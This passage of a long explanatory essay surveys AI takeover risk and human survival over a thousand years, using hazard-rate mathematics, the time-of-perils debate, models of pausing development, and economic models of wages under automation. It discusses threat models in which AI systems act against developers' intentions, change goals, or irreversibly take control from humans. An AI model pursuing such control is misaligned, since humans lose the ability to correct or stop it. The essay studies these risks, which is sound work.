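# AI takeover and human survival over a thousand years: arguments, evidence and the limits of forecasting

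## The question, and how risk adds up over time

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive control over what happens in the world, by force or gradually, whether or not humans survive. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and professional forecasters have written about how likely this is and what would follow. Most of their work, like most public argument about AI, covers only the next few years or decades, and often focuses on jobs. A smaller part bears on whether humans will still exist in a thousand years, and whether they will still decide anything important.

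A forecast of whether humans will survive to 2035 may be nearly worthless as a guide to whether they will survive to 3026. Suppose one person thinks the risk of human extinction is 1% per century and another thinks it is 20%. Their forecasts for 2035 are almost the same, with the first giving humans a 99.9% chance of survival and the second 98%. For 3026, the first gives 90% and the second 11%. If humans are still here in 2035, both people will look right, because nine years is too short for their disagreement to show.

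### Surviving, staying in control, living well

"Will humanity be all right?" combines the questions of whether people survive, whether they stay in control of AI, and whether they live well. These can have different answers. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone without any AI being in charge. AI systems could run the economy, the armies and the governments while billions of people live on in comfort. Or humans could keep full control of AI and live miserably under a regime they created themselves.

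*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a range of possible outcomes. It considers biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilization and meaningful human agency separately, and a death toll measures only the first.

Extinction, loss of control and displacement are different outcomes. Extinction means that no humans are left. Loss of control means that humans can no longer stop or correct the AI systems that matter. Displacement means that AI has replaced humans as the main force that determines the future. It need not be violent or even bad, since people might hand over power willingly and be glad they did. Humans must exist to be in control, so the chance that they are in control in 3026 cannot be higher than the chance that they exist. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% per century, and the risk of losing control by any route, including extinction,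 is 5%. After ten centuries, the chance that humans exist is about 90%, and the chance that they are in control is about 60%. The difference, about 30%, is the chance that they are alive but not in control. These probabilities don't measure how well they would live.

Writers also use the same words for different events, so a 10% risk can mean different things from different writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition of existential risk covers both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), models only extinction, partly because the other cases are hard to model. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people could survive.

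Permanence also matters, because the mathematics below applies to an event that happens once and can't be undone. Extinction is such an event, but loss of control may not be, since a thousand years is long enough to lose control and regain it, perhaps more than once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a description of who holds power at one moment cannot establish that the arrangement is irreversible.

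### From a hazard rate to a chance of survival

The hazard rate, written $h(t)$, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability, $S(T)$, is the chance that no such catastrophe has happened by date $T$. To get from one to the other, cut the period into short intervals of length $dt$. The chance of coming through one interval is $1 - h(t)\,dt$. The chance of coming through all of them is the product of these terms, and as the intervals shrink the product becomes

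$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

The integral is the cumulative hazard, which is not a probability and can exceed 1. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 per month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11%. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

If every century has the same probability $r$ of catastrophe, the chance of surviving $N$ centuries is $(1-r)^N$. Thorstad calls $r$ the period risk and $1-(1-r)^N$ the cumulative risk.

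| Risk in each century | Survival after 1 century | After 5 centuries | After 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| One in six | 83% | 40% | 16% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

The table includes a one-in-six row because the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), gave roughly that figure for existential catastrophe from all causes this century. His estimate covers only one century, so the 16% figure depends on a large extra assumption, that the next nine centuries are just as dangerous. At a constant, known rate, survival for a thousand years is more likely than not only if the risk is below about 6.7% per century.

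Thorstad complains that people who argue about existential risk tend to quote cumulative figures and forget how low the risk per century must be to achieve them. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. People alive today can mostly affect only the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. Suppose the risk is one in six in every century, and an enormous effort halves it for this century alone. The chance of surviving ten centuries then rises from 16% to 18%. If the danger were going to end with this century anyway, the same effort would raise that chance from 83% to 92%.

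### Russell's version, and what happened to it

The argument predates worry about AI. Bertrand Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, applied it to accidental nuclear war. American radar had mistaken flights of wild birds for Soviet missiles several times, and the moon at least once, and bombers had set off before anyone caught the mistake. Russell wrote that such a war was not very probable in any given month, but that the probability grew with time and became "almost a certainty" if the cold war continued. He thought scientific man might survive ten or even a hundred years with luck, but not for ever.

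This is hard to fault as a claim about how risk accumulates, but Russell and others also put dates on it. In *Civil disobedience*, Russell (1961) quoted the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who had called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at the most. *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* reprints an April 1961 speech in which Russell told young campaigners in Birmingham that it was "in the highest degree improbable" that any of them would be alive in ten years unless the great powers radically changed their policies.

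Sixty-five years have passed, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A generous reading of "in the highest degree improbable" is a 10% chance of getting through each decade without nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of getting through sixty-five years would have been about three in ten million, so the record refutes Snow's certainty. But the chance would be 52% at a risk of 1% a year and 94% at 0.1% a year, so the record favors the lower rate by less than two to one. It therefore does very little to distinguish between these two rates, even though 1% a year would almost surely bring a nuclear war within a thousand years and 0.1% would leave a fair chance of avoiding one.

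Russell's forecast also applied only if policies did not change, and they did. In 1963, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a test-ban treaty. The years without nuclear war may therefore be partly due to a falling risk rather than one that was low from the start. The Oman Observer's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* makes the related objection that comparisons with coin tosses assume each period is independent of the last. It likens human affairs to loaded dice, in which one throw changes the odds on the next, and argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely during the Cuban missile crisis.

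That is a good objection to a constant rate, but the survival formula still holds, because $h(t)$ can rise and fall with events. The article also reports the abolitionists' view that halving the risk every year would still never bring it to zero. That is true, but the sum can stay small. A risk of 1% in the first year that halves every year afterwards adds up to about 2% over all future time. (The article's other example, a 1% chance every 40 years, comes to 87% over 8,000 years, not 99%.) Catastrophe is inevitable only if the hazard's total over time grows without limit, and a hazard that falls fast enough has a finite total. Matthew Rendall (2022) includes the necessary proviso in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, where he writes that catastrophe is certain in the long run "if nothing is done".

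### Dangers that last and dangers that pass

Arguments about AI and the far future rely heavily on a distinction Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as that from asteroids or the possession of nuclear weapons, builds up for as long as a situation lasts. A step risk comes from making a transition, and humanity runs it once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives as its leading example of a step risk the creation of the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field.

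In the formula a step is a single factor. With a step risk $p$ and a background hazard $h(t)$,

$$S(T) = (1-p)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

If humanity faces a 10% risk only once, its chance of having survived that danger is 90% at any later date, whether 2126 or 3026. If it faces a 10% risk every century, its chance of survival is 90% after one century, 35% after ten and about 0.5% after fifty. If it faces the one-time risk plus a background risk of 1% per century, its chance of surviving ten centuries is 81%.

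McAleese calls AI a step rather than a state, arguing that total risk would probably stop growing once superintelligence exists, because either the catastrophe has happened or an AI with the right goals is powerful enough to prevent all the others. The second outcome depends on a generous definition of such an AI, as one that is no danger itself, can remove every other danger and stays that way. That AI would certainly stop risk from accumulating, but much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can build it and whether it would stay that way for a thousand years.

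Gan attributes both kinds of hazard to AI. A deployed model poses a state risk, because each month of use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model adds a step risk, which depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly. Step risks can recur, and ten transitions with a 10% risk each leave about a 35% chance of survival, the same as a 10% risk in each of ten centuries. So if every century brings a new kind of AI as unfamiliar as the last, the repeated step risks in practice add up like a state risk.

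The two kinds of hazard also support opposite answers on whether to slow down. In Gan's model, spreading the same progress over more months adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the time to make the models safer. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on giving AI the right goals lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes together at one in 10,000 per century, or about 0.0001% a year. If natural risks were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. Delay would increase the total risk only if the other dangers added up to more than about 1% a year. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and the one-point-a-year figure in particular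 has little support, but weighing the yearly reduction in AI risk against the yearly risk from other dangers is the right way to judge a delay.

### When nobody knows the rate

The examples so far assume a known rate, but nobody knows the real one. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer who has applied risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, compares two possible rates of failure. He considers the danger tolerable if deterrence fails at a rate of one in 100 million per year, which is comparable to the chance of an extinction-level asteroid. At 1% per year, a child born today is more likely than not to see a nuclear war in an 85-year life. Over a thousand years, the first rate gives a 99.999% chance of no nuclear war, and the second gives a chance of about one in 23,000. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* uses a rate in between, 0.1% per year, which gives a risk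 of about 1% over ten years, 10% over a hundred and 63% over a thousand.

When the rate is uncertain, the chance of survival should be calculated for each candidate rate and then averaged. Averaging the rates first and putting the result into the formula gives too low a chance of survival. Of the two people in 2026, one believes the rate is 1% per century and the other believes it is 20%. Over ten centuries, those rates give survival probabilities of 90% and 11%. If each person has an even chance of being right, the overall chance of survival is about 51%. The average rate, 10.5%, would give only 33%.

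If half of a thousand worlds face a 1% risk each century and the other half face a 20% risk, about 452 of the low-risk worlds and 54 of the high-risk worlds will survive ten centuries. That is 506 worlds, or 51%. Surviving ten centuries raises the probability that a world is low-risk from 50% to about 89%. An observer who doesn't know which rate applies would initially put the risk for the next century at 10.5%, then lower that estimate to 9.5% after one century of survival, 5.9% after five and about 3% after ten.

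Each of these worlds is as dangerous in its eleventh century as in its first, and only the observer's estimate of the danger has fallen. A long record without disaster looks much the same whether people have reduced the danger or were lucky enough to face a small one from the start.

The gap between the two methods' estimates widens with time. Over fifty centuries, the average rate gives a 0.4% chance of survival and the mixture gives 30%, nearly all of it from the low-risk worlds. So over very long periods, even a modest probability that the hazard is low can affect the estimate of survival more than the best single guess at the hazard does.

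The 51% figure assumes that one of the two rates is true and applies in every century. If each century's rate were instead independently 1% or 20%, with equal probability, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 33%, and having survived so far would give no information about the risk in the next century. Real history is probably a mix of the two, because some facts about how dangerous a technology is are lasting, while who holds power at a given time depends a good deal on luck.

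The arithmetic does not determine what the hazard rate is or whether it falls, and over a thousand years the second can matter as much as the first. If Ord's one in six stays constant from century to century, the probability of survival to 3026 is 16%. If the hazard starts at the same level but halves every century, the probability is 69% and barely falls after that. Some writers expect the hazard to fall much more steeply and then stay very low, a view they call the time of perils hypothesis. Anyone who gives a probability for human survival so far ahead, as some forecasters have done for the year 3023, is taking a position on both the hazard rate and how it changes.

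## Risk models: whether the danger from AI passes or persists

The time of perils hypothesis holds that today's high risk will soon fall and then stay very low. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined intelligent beings on many planets discovering science and quickly building things that can destroy them. Some learn to limit what they have built and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the others die out. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the hinge of history, and thought humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely for the next few centuries. Ord, who put this century's risk at one in six, treats humanity as a collective agent still in its infancy and hopes it will grow up.

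AI is one of the main dangers to human survival, but it might also help protect against such dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit human interests, could advise on the consequences of decisions that affect the whole world, help to avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If it kept doing this well, building it would be the single step that McAleese describes. With a 20% risk this century and a 0.1% risk in each later one, humanity would have a 79% chance of surviving to 3026.

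If an AI ends the time of perils by becoming powerful enough to stop every other danger, people could be safe but may no longer be in control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models several futures after an AI takeover. Even in the best of them, a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy for the good of humans, who can no longer interfere with it. Such a stable arrangement could also become locked in, whether good or bad.

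### How fast the hazard has to fall

As with nuclear war, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever only if the total hazard is finite:

$$\int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt < \infty.$$

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 in the first century. If it halves every century, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which comes to 0.2. The chance of surviving for ever is then $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%. If the hazard stays at 0.1, the total reaches 1 after ten centuries, and the chance of surviving that long is 37%. It keeps falling towards zero after that.

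A hazard that shrinks towards zero can still add up to an infinite total. Suppose it is 0.1 in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The chance of survival is then 75% after ten centuries, 47% after a thousand and 24% after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. Over the first ten centuries, though, the result is not much worse than the 82% chance if the hazard halves each century. Much of the philosophical literature is about millions or billions of years, over which a tiny permanent risk is fatal, but survival to 3026 is likely if the hazards of the next ten centuries have a small sum.

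### Why the danger might persist

The hopeful story treats superintelligence as a single step. But if developers go on building stronger systems, both the step risks and the state risk continue. Gan puts the two into one equation. With the symbols changed to fit those used so far, it is

$$h(t) = \left[a(F) + b(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-K}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model, $a(F)$ is the state hazard of having a model that capable, and $b(F)$ is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. $K$ is the stock of safety knowledge, measured so that adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. If capability stops rising, whether because of a ban or because technology has reached its limits, the step hazard disappears but the state hazard remains. So long-run survival depends on whether safety knowledge grows faster than the danger from new models, and on whether old knowledge still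 works on new models.

Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The modeled period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. The 75% is the group's judgment, while surveys of AI researchers have given medians of 5% to 10%. In Gan's version, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and progress is fastest.

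A rule that cuts capability research from the usual half of computing power to 7.7% delays the final model by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the state hazard added by this delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the current model is still in use. Let $m$ be the safety knowledge gained in a month of pausing, $A$ the total hazard still ahead and $w$ the monthly hazard of standing still. If the lab afterwards resumes the path it was on, a month's pause saves about

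$$mA - w$$

of total hazard. At the start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The saving shrinks as development goes on and turns negative around month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to be made safer. A 12-month pause at the very start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

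Researchers may learn more from stronger models, which is a reason to pause later. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin the pause is then month 9. Waiting until then instead of pausing immediately lowers the risk only slightly, from 30% to 27%, and allows nine months of progress towards more dangerous models.

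A pause can lower the risk a little even if no one learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab afterwards spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points for this reason alone. This result depends on assuming that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, which many people who worry about a sudden leap after a pause would reject.

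Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. In the scenario, the cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, and the limit is 12 months. No rule can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is at least 69% as productive, a lab can meet both by spending a year on safety research alone and then following its original path a year late, with its spare computing power still going to safety. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so nobody knows whether its real productivity is above or below these thresholds. If it is only a quarter of what the scenario assumes, the cap raises the risk by 20 points, because the hazard, though lower, lasts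 for many more months.

The main scenario includes danger only until the final model is complete, on the ground that an AI still under control by then could help to align its successors. This is the time of perils hypothesis on a scale of months. A hazard of 0.0492 a month, if it continued, would leave a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe for one year and practically none for a century. An even chance of avoiding it for a thousand years would require a hazard about 850 times lower. The cap is therefore reasonable for a short period but would be disastrous as a permanent standard.

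Gan also tries versions in which the danger continues. In one, the hazard starts at its level when the final model was completed, and further safety research halves it about every eight months. The total hazard is then finite, so the danger passes, but about five sixths of the total comes after the final model exists. If the research stopped, the hazard would stop falling.

Growiec and Prettner give other reasons why the danger might persist after powerful AI arrives. An AI's goals may change as it develops or learns important new facts. Extinction may come at once, or much later, when the AI gains a new capability or when a risk that has been growing unnoticed materializes. They also expect any takeover to be irreversible. If they are right, a peaceful first century under AI would be weaker evidence of safety than a peaceful century usually is, and people who became worried in the second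 century could do nothing about it.

How much a rising risk matters depends on whether it has an upper bound. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.01% a year and rises in proportion to economic output. Growiec and Prettner think that full automation could push output growth towards the historical growth rate of computing power, 20% to 30% a year. At 25%, with no upper bound on the hazard, humanity would have an even chance of going extinct within 33 years and almost no chance of surviving for 50. If the hazard rose at the same rate but stopped at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 37%. Physical limits on output would eventually stop the hazard from rising, but by then it might already be far too high. Even if the hazard levelled off, the chance of survival would keep falling towards zero as long as the hazard stayed at a fixed level above zero.

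Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might refuse to develop the AI at all. They find that this conclusion can reverse only if well-being at each moment can rise without limit as people get richer, so that the benefits of a vastly richer future outweigh the risk of extinction.

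### What a constant risk does to the value of the future

Many of the people who think risk is very high this century also think that reducing it has astronomical value, since the whole future is at stake. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), shows that these beliefs fit together badly unless the risk will soon fall. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth $v$, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, $r$. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

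$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later centuries as they are. The chance of getting through this century rises by $fr$. Getting through is worth $v$ for this century plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything after it, which is $v/r$ in all. The gain is therefore

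$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

If the risk is the same in every century, halving this century's risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points adds less when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 50 years if the risk is 0.2%, but only six months if it is 20%.

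Later centuries may be worth more than this one, so Thorstad also calculates the value of reducing risk when value grows over time. At a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries if value is constant, 0.5 if it grows linearly, and 4.5 if it grows with the square of time. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5 centuries. Growth makes a much larger difference when risk is low. With squared growth and a 0.2% risk per century, the same cut is worth 49,950 centuries. But growth is not a safe assumption. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* cites a demographic projection in which birth rates stay low and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

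The same reasoning applies to work on a single danger. *Three mistakes* revises an estimate of the cost of reducing the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version, the original estimate was between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% in every century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because people saved from a pandemic soon face the other dangers. Making AI safe would likewise be worth less if other dangers stayed high, and more if safe AI removed them.

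A short time of perils changes the value of reducing risk this century. The table assumes a 20% risk in each perilous century. Its last two columns give the value, in present-day centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the perilous period | Survival for ten centuries, if later risk is 1% | Survival for ten centuries, if later risk is 0.1% | Value of the cut, if later risk is 1% | Value of the cut, if later risk is 0.1% |
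|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 59% | 63% | 1.6 | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 31% | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The value of the cut in risk depends heavily on the later risk, because most of that value lies in the very distant future. Survival to 3026 depends mainly on how soon the perilous period ends, and hardly at all on whether the later risk is 1% or 0.1% a century. Someone can therefore accept everything Thorstad says about astronomical value and still think humanity has a decent chance of lasting a thousand years.

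### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect risk to fall, including that humanity will become wiser, and finds them weak. He complains that Sagan and Ord say little about how humanity would become wiser or how much it would help, and he tries to estimate the effect of one part of it, greater unity. A government that answers to 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect if it answered to everyone, so it should care at most twenty times as much about extinction. For China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the factor would be below seven. That would help, but pessimists need risk to fall much further. He also doubts that voters would accept a government far more patient than they are.

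Growing wealth is another reason the danger might pass. In a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people who grow richer gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety technology can also be dangerous itself, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, though each country would rather let the others pay.

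Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up only a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over the whole Earth would be stopped by a few colonists on Mars. The distances between stars might give people years of warning, but settling many star systems would take millennia.

Thorstad mentions the argument that AI itself will end the time of perils only in a footnote, where he sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. This is a large gap for anyone interested in AI, since superintelligence is the only proposed mechanism that could plausibly act quickly on nearly every danger at once. His paper gives good reasons not to expect wisdom, wealth or space settlement to lower the risk, but it doesn't address whether AI could.

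The best reply to Thorstad is that anyone who accepts Ord's figures already believes the risk per century has risen more than 1,600-fold, from a natural risk of one in 10,000 to one in six. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries. They had a 74% chance of lasting that long at the lower rate, but no realistic chance at the higher one. This rise accounts for most of what is surprising in the time of perils hypothesis, and after one change of that size, a second would not be strange. A general preference for simple, constant rates is therefore no reason to expect high risk forever, because the rate hasn't been constant.

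This seems right, and it removes the presumption against the hypothesis, but it does much less to support it. Risk rose because technology became more powerful, which will probably continue. The risk could rise further, swing up and down, or drift without a trend. A fall to a very low level within a century or two is one possibility among many. People alive in 3026 could fairly infer that the risk had fallen, since few worlds survive ten centuries at a 20% risk per century, but nobody can use that inference now.

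Another reply is that the required fall has precedent. Cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% per century is a 200-fold reduction, and engineers have made aircraft safer by comparable factors. But they did so partly by studying crashes, whereas Growiec and Prettner stress that aligning an AI that takes over must work on the first critical try.

Another possible error in Thorstad's model is that it keeps risk constant after the perilous period. Killing everyone should get harder as people become more numerous and more spread out. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing all of them would be one in ten billion. But a hostile superintelligence would endanger all ten at once, so the risks would not be independent. The same is true of any technology that lets one person in any settlement destroy the rest.

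### A thousand years as one person's life

Bostrom's 2026 paper brings the long horizon down to individual lives. It counts only the interests of people who already exist and asks when superintelligence would be best for them. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for good. That would mean about 1,400 more years on average, and a 49% chance of living for another thousand. If a launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

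$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so people will also die if superintelligence is not built. The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit also depends on people valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, it falls to 44%.

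The simple test also offers only two options, launching now or never. Bostrom's fuller models allow waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch, $m_1$ the rate after a successful one, and $r$ now the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. His formula implies that the best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

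Until then, the benefit of a lower chance of a failed launch outweighs the deaths that occur during another year of waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level every year, the best wait is about nine years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If the risk halves every year instead, the best wait is about four years. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching at once with a 50% risk is best under the formula, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Long waits are best only when the risk is very high and safety progress is slow but not negligible.

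Other changes move the date but keep this pattern. A 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from nine years to eleven. The wait is shorter if people expect life after the launch to be much better than life now, and longer if they care less about each extra year of an already long life. Curing aging without superintelligence could make the wait much longer, since fewer people would die in the meantime. Giving priority to the worst off tends to shorten it, because the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch.

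The most practical change to the model is to let the rate of safety progress vary over time. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when they can study it directly and use it in their work. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, launching sooner if safety tests go well and later if they don't. He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to militaries or less careful countries, or computing power could accumulate and make the eventual jump in capability more abrupt. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

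The main objection is to what the models leave out. They count only the life-years of existing people, so the loss of all future generations does not make extinction any worse than the early deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the wider view for later work. But existing people also care whether their children outlive them and whether humanity goes on, and many would refuse a 90% chance of human extinction in return for a 10% chance of a very long life. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as living for 1,400 years in permanent servitude to a few people who control a superintelligence.

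Whether the danger passes or persists makes little difference to the gamble for someone who otherwise expects to die in 40 years, but it makes a large difference to human survival. Suppose humanity still faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century after a successful launch. Life expectancy after the launch falls from 1,400 years to about 570, and the limit in the simple test falls only from 97% to 93%. The same risk would cut humanity's chance of surviving the next ten centuries by about two thirds.

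The best time to launch also depends on whether the goal is to benefit existing people or only to ensure that humanity survives. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. Suppose also that all other dangers to humanity add up to 0.1% a year until the launch and vanish after a successful one. Waiting nine years is best for existing people and gives humanity about an 81% chance of survival. Someone who cared only about human survival would wait about 38 years, launch at a risk of 1%, and give humanity a 95% chance.

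## Economic models: from lost jobs to human survival

Economists have studied what AI does to jobs much more closely than what it might do to human survival. The two subjects are connected because most people live on what they or their families earn from work. If AI eventually does all work more cheaply than humans can, people will need a lasting claim on food, land and energy that doesn't depend on their work.

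### What the labor figures show

The effects on jobs so far are small and hard to attribute to AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies with mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to which firms had adopted the technology. Davis found that employment in exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen.

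Karger and colleagues, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, also ran their own survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (top performers in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The median forecast for US economic growth around 2030 was about 2.5% a year in every group, close to the recent rate. The median economist expected labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. An aging population would explain much of the decline.

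The survey also covered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecasts under it were growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and labor force participation of 55% in 2050, with about 10 million American jobs lost to AI. The AI experts' medians were 5.3% growth and 54% participation. These forecasts are quite uncertain. The economists' combined forecasts for this scenario gave about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050, a level without precedent in modern America.

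The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, aging and shortages of energy and chips. Most of these are reasons to expect a delay, and a delay of thirty years would hardly matter to someone asking about 3026. The forecasts also stop at 2050 and don't cover whether the people still at work could live on their wages or would have any say over what the economy produces.

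Even accurate forecasts of mild effects would not rule out an eventual collapse in human wages, because models that predict one often have wages rising first. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects AI to raise wages until automation passes some threshold, after which they fall suddenly. Rising wages in 2030 would therefore fit the pessimistic models about as well as the optimistic ones.

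### When wages hold up, and when they don't

Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, all of them necessary, and AI takes over nine. Output now depends on how fast people can do the tenth, so their time becomes more valuable and their wages rise. But the workers who did the other nine tasks need jobs too. As automation spreads, they crowd into the work that is left, and wages can start to fall before the last task is automated. In a simplified projection by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

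Once AI can do a job, employers don't have to pay a person more than the AI would cost. Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that wages therefore converge in the long run to the value of the computing power needed to replace the work. If AI needs $k$ units of computing to do an hour of someone's work, and each unit costs $p$, the hourly wage can't stay above $pk$.

That cost has been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. If AI could just match the price of a $50-an-hour job today, three more years at that pace would cut the AI's price to about two cents an hour. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI measured performance on math, science and games rather than whole jobs, and many jobs require physical work. AI workers are also not yet abundant. Epoch AI estimates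 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open models.

While AI is scarce, comparative advantage protects human wages. Suppose an AI system does as much tutoring in an hour as ten human tutors, but can earn $1,000 in that hour by doing research. Replacing one tutor for an hour would take six minutes of the AI's time, in which it could earn $100 from research, so tutors can charge up to $100 an hour even though the AI is better at both jobs. Now suppose copies become so plentiful that an hour of the AI's time costs $1. The tutor still has a comparative advantage in tutoring, but can charge at most ten cents an hour.

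This is why the researcher Matthew Barnett rejects comparative advantage as a guarantee. It shows that two parties gain by trading, not that either gains enough to eat. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace humans in every kind of work, and starts from a standard production function. With $N$ for land, it is

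$$Y = A\,L^a K^b N^c, \qquad a+b+c=1.$$

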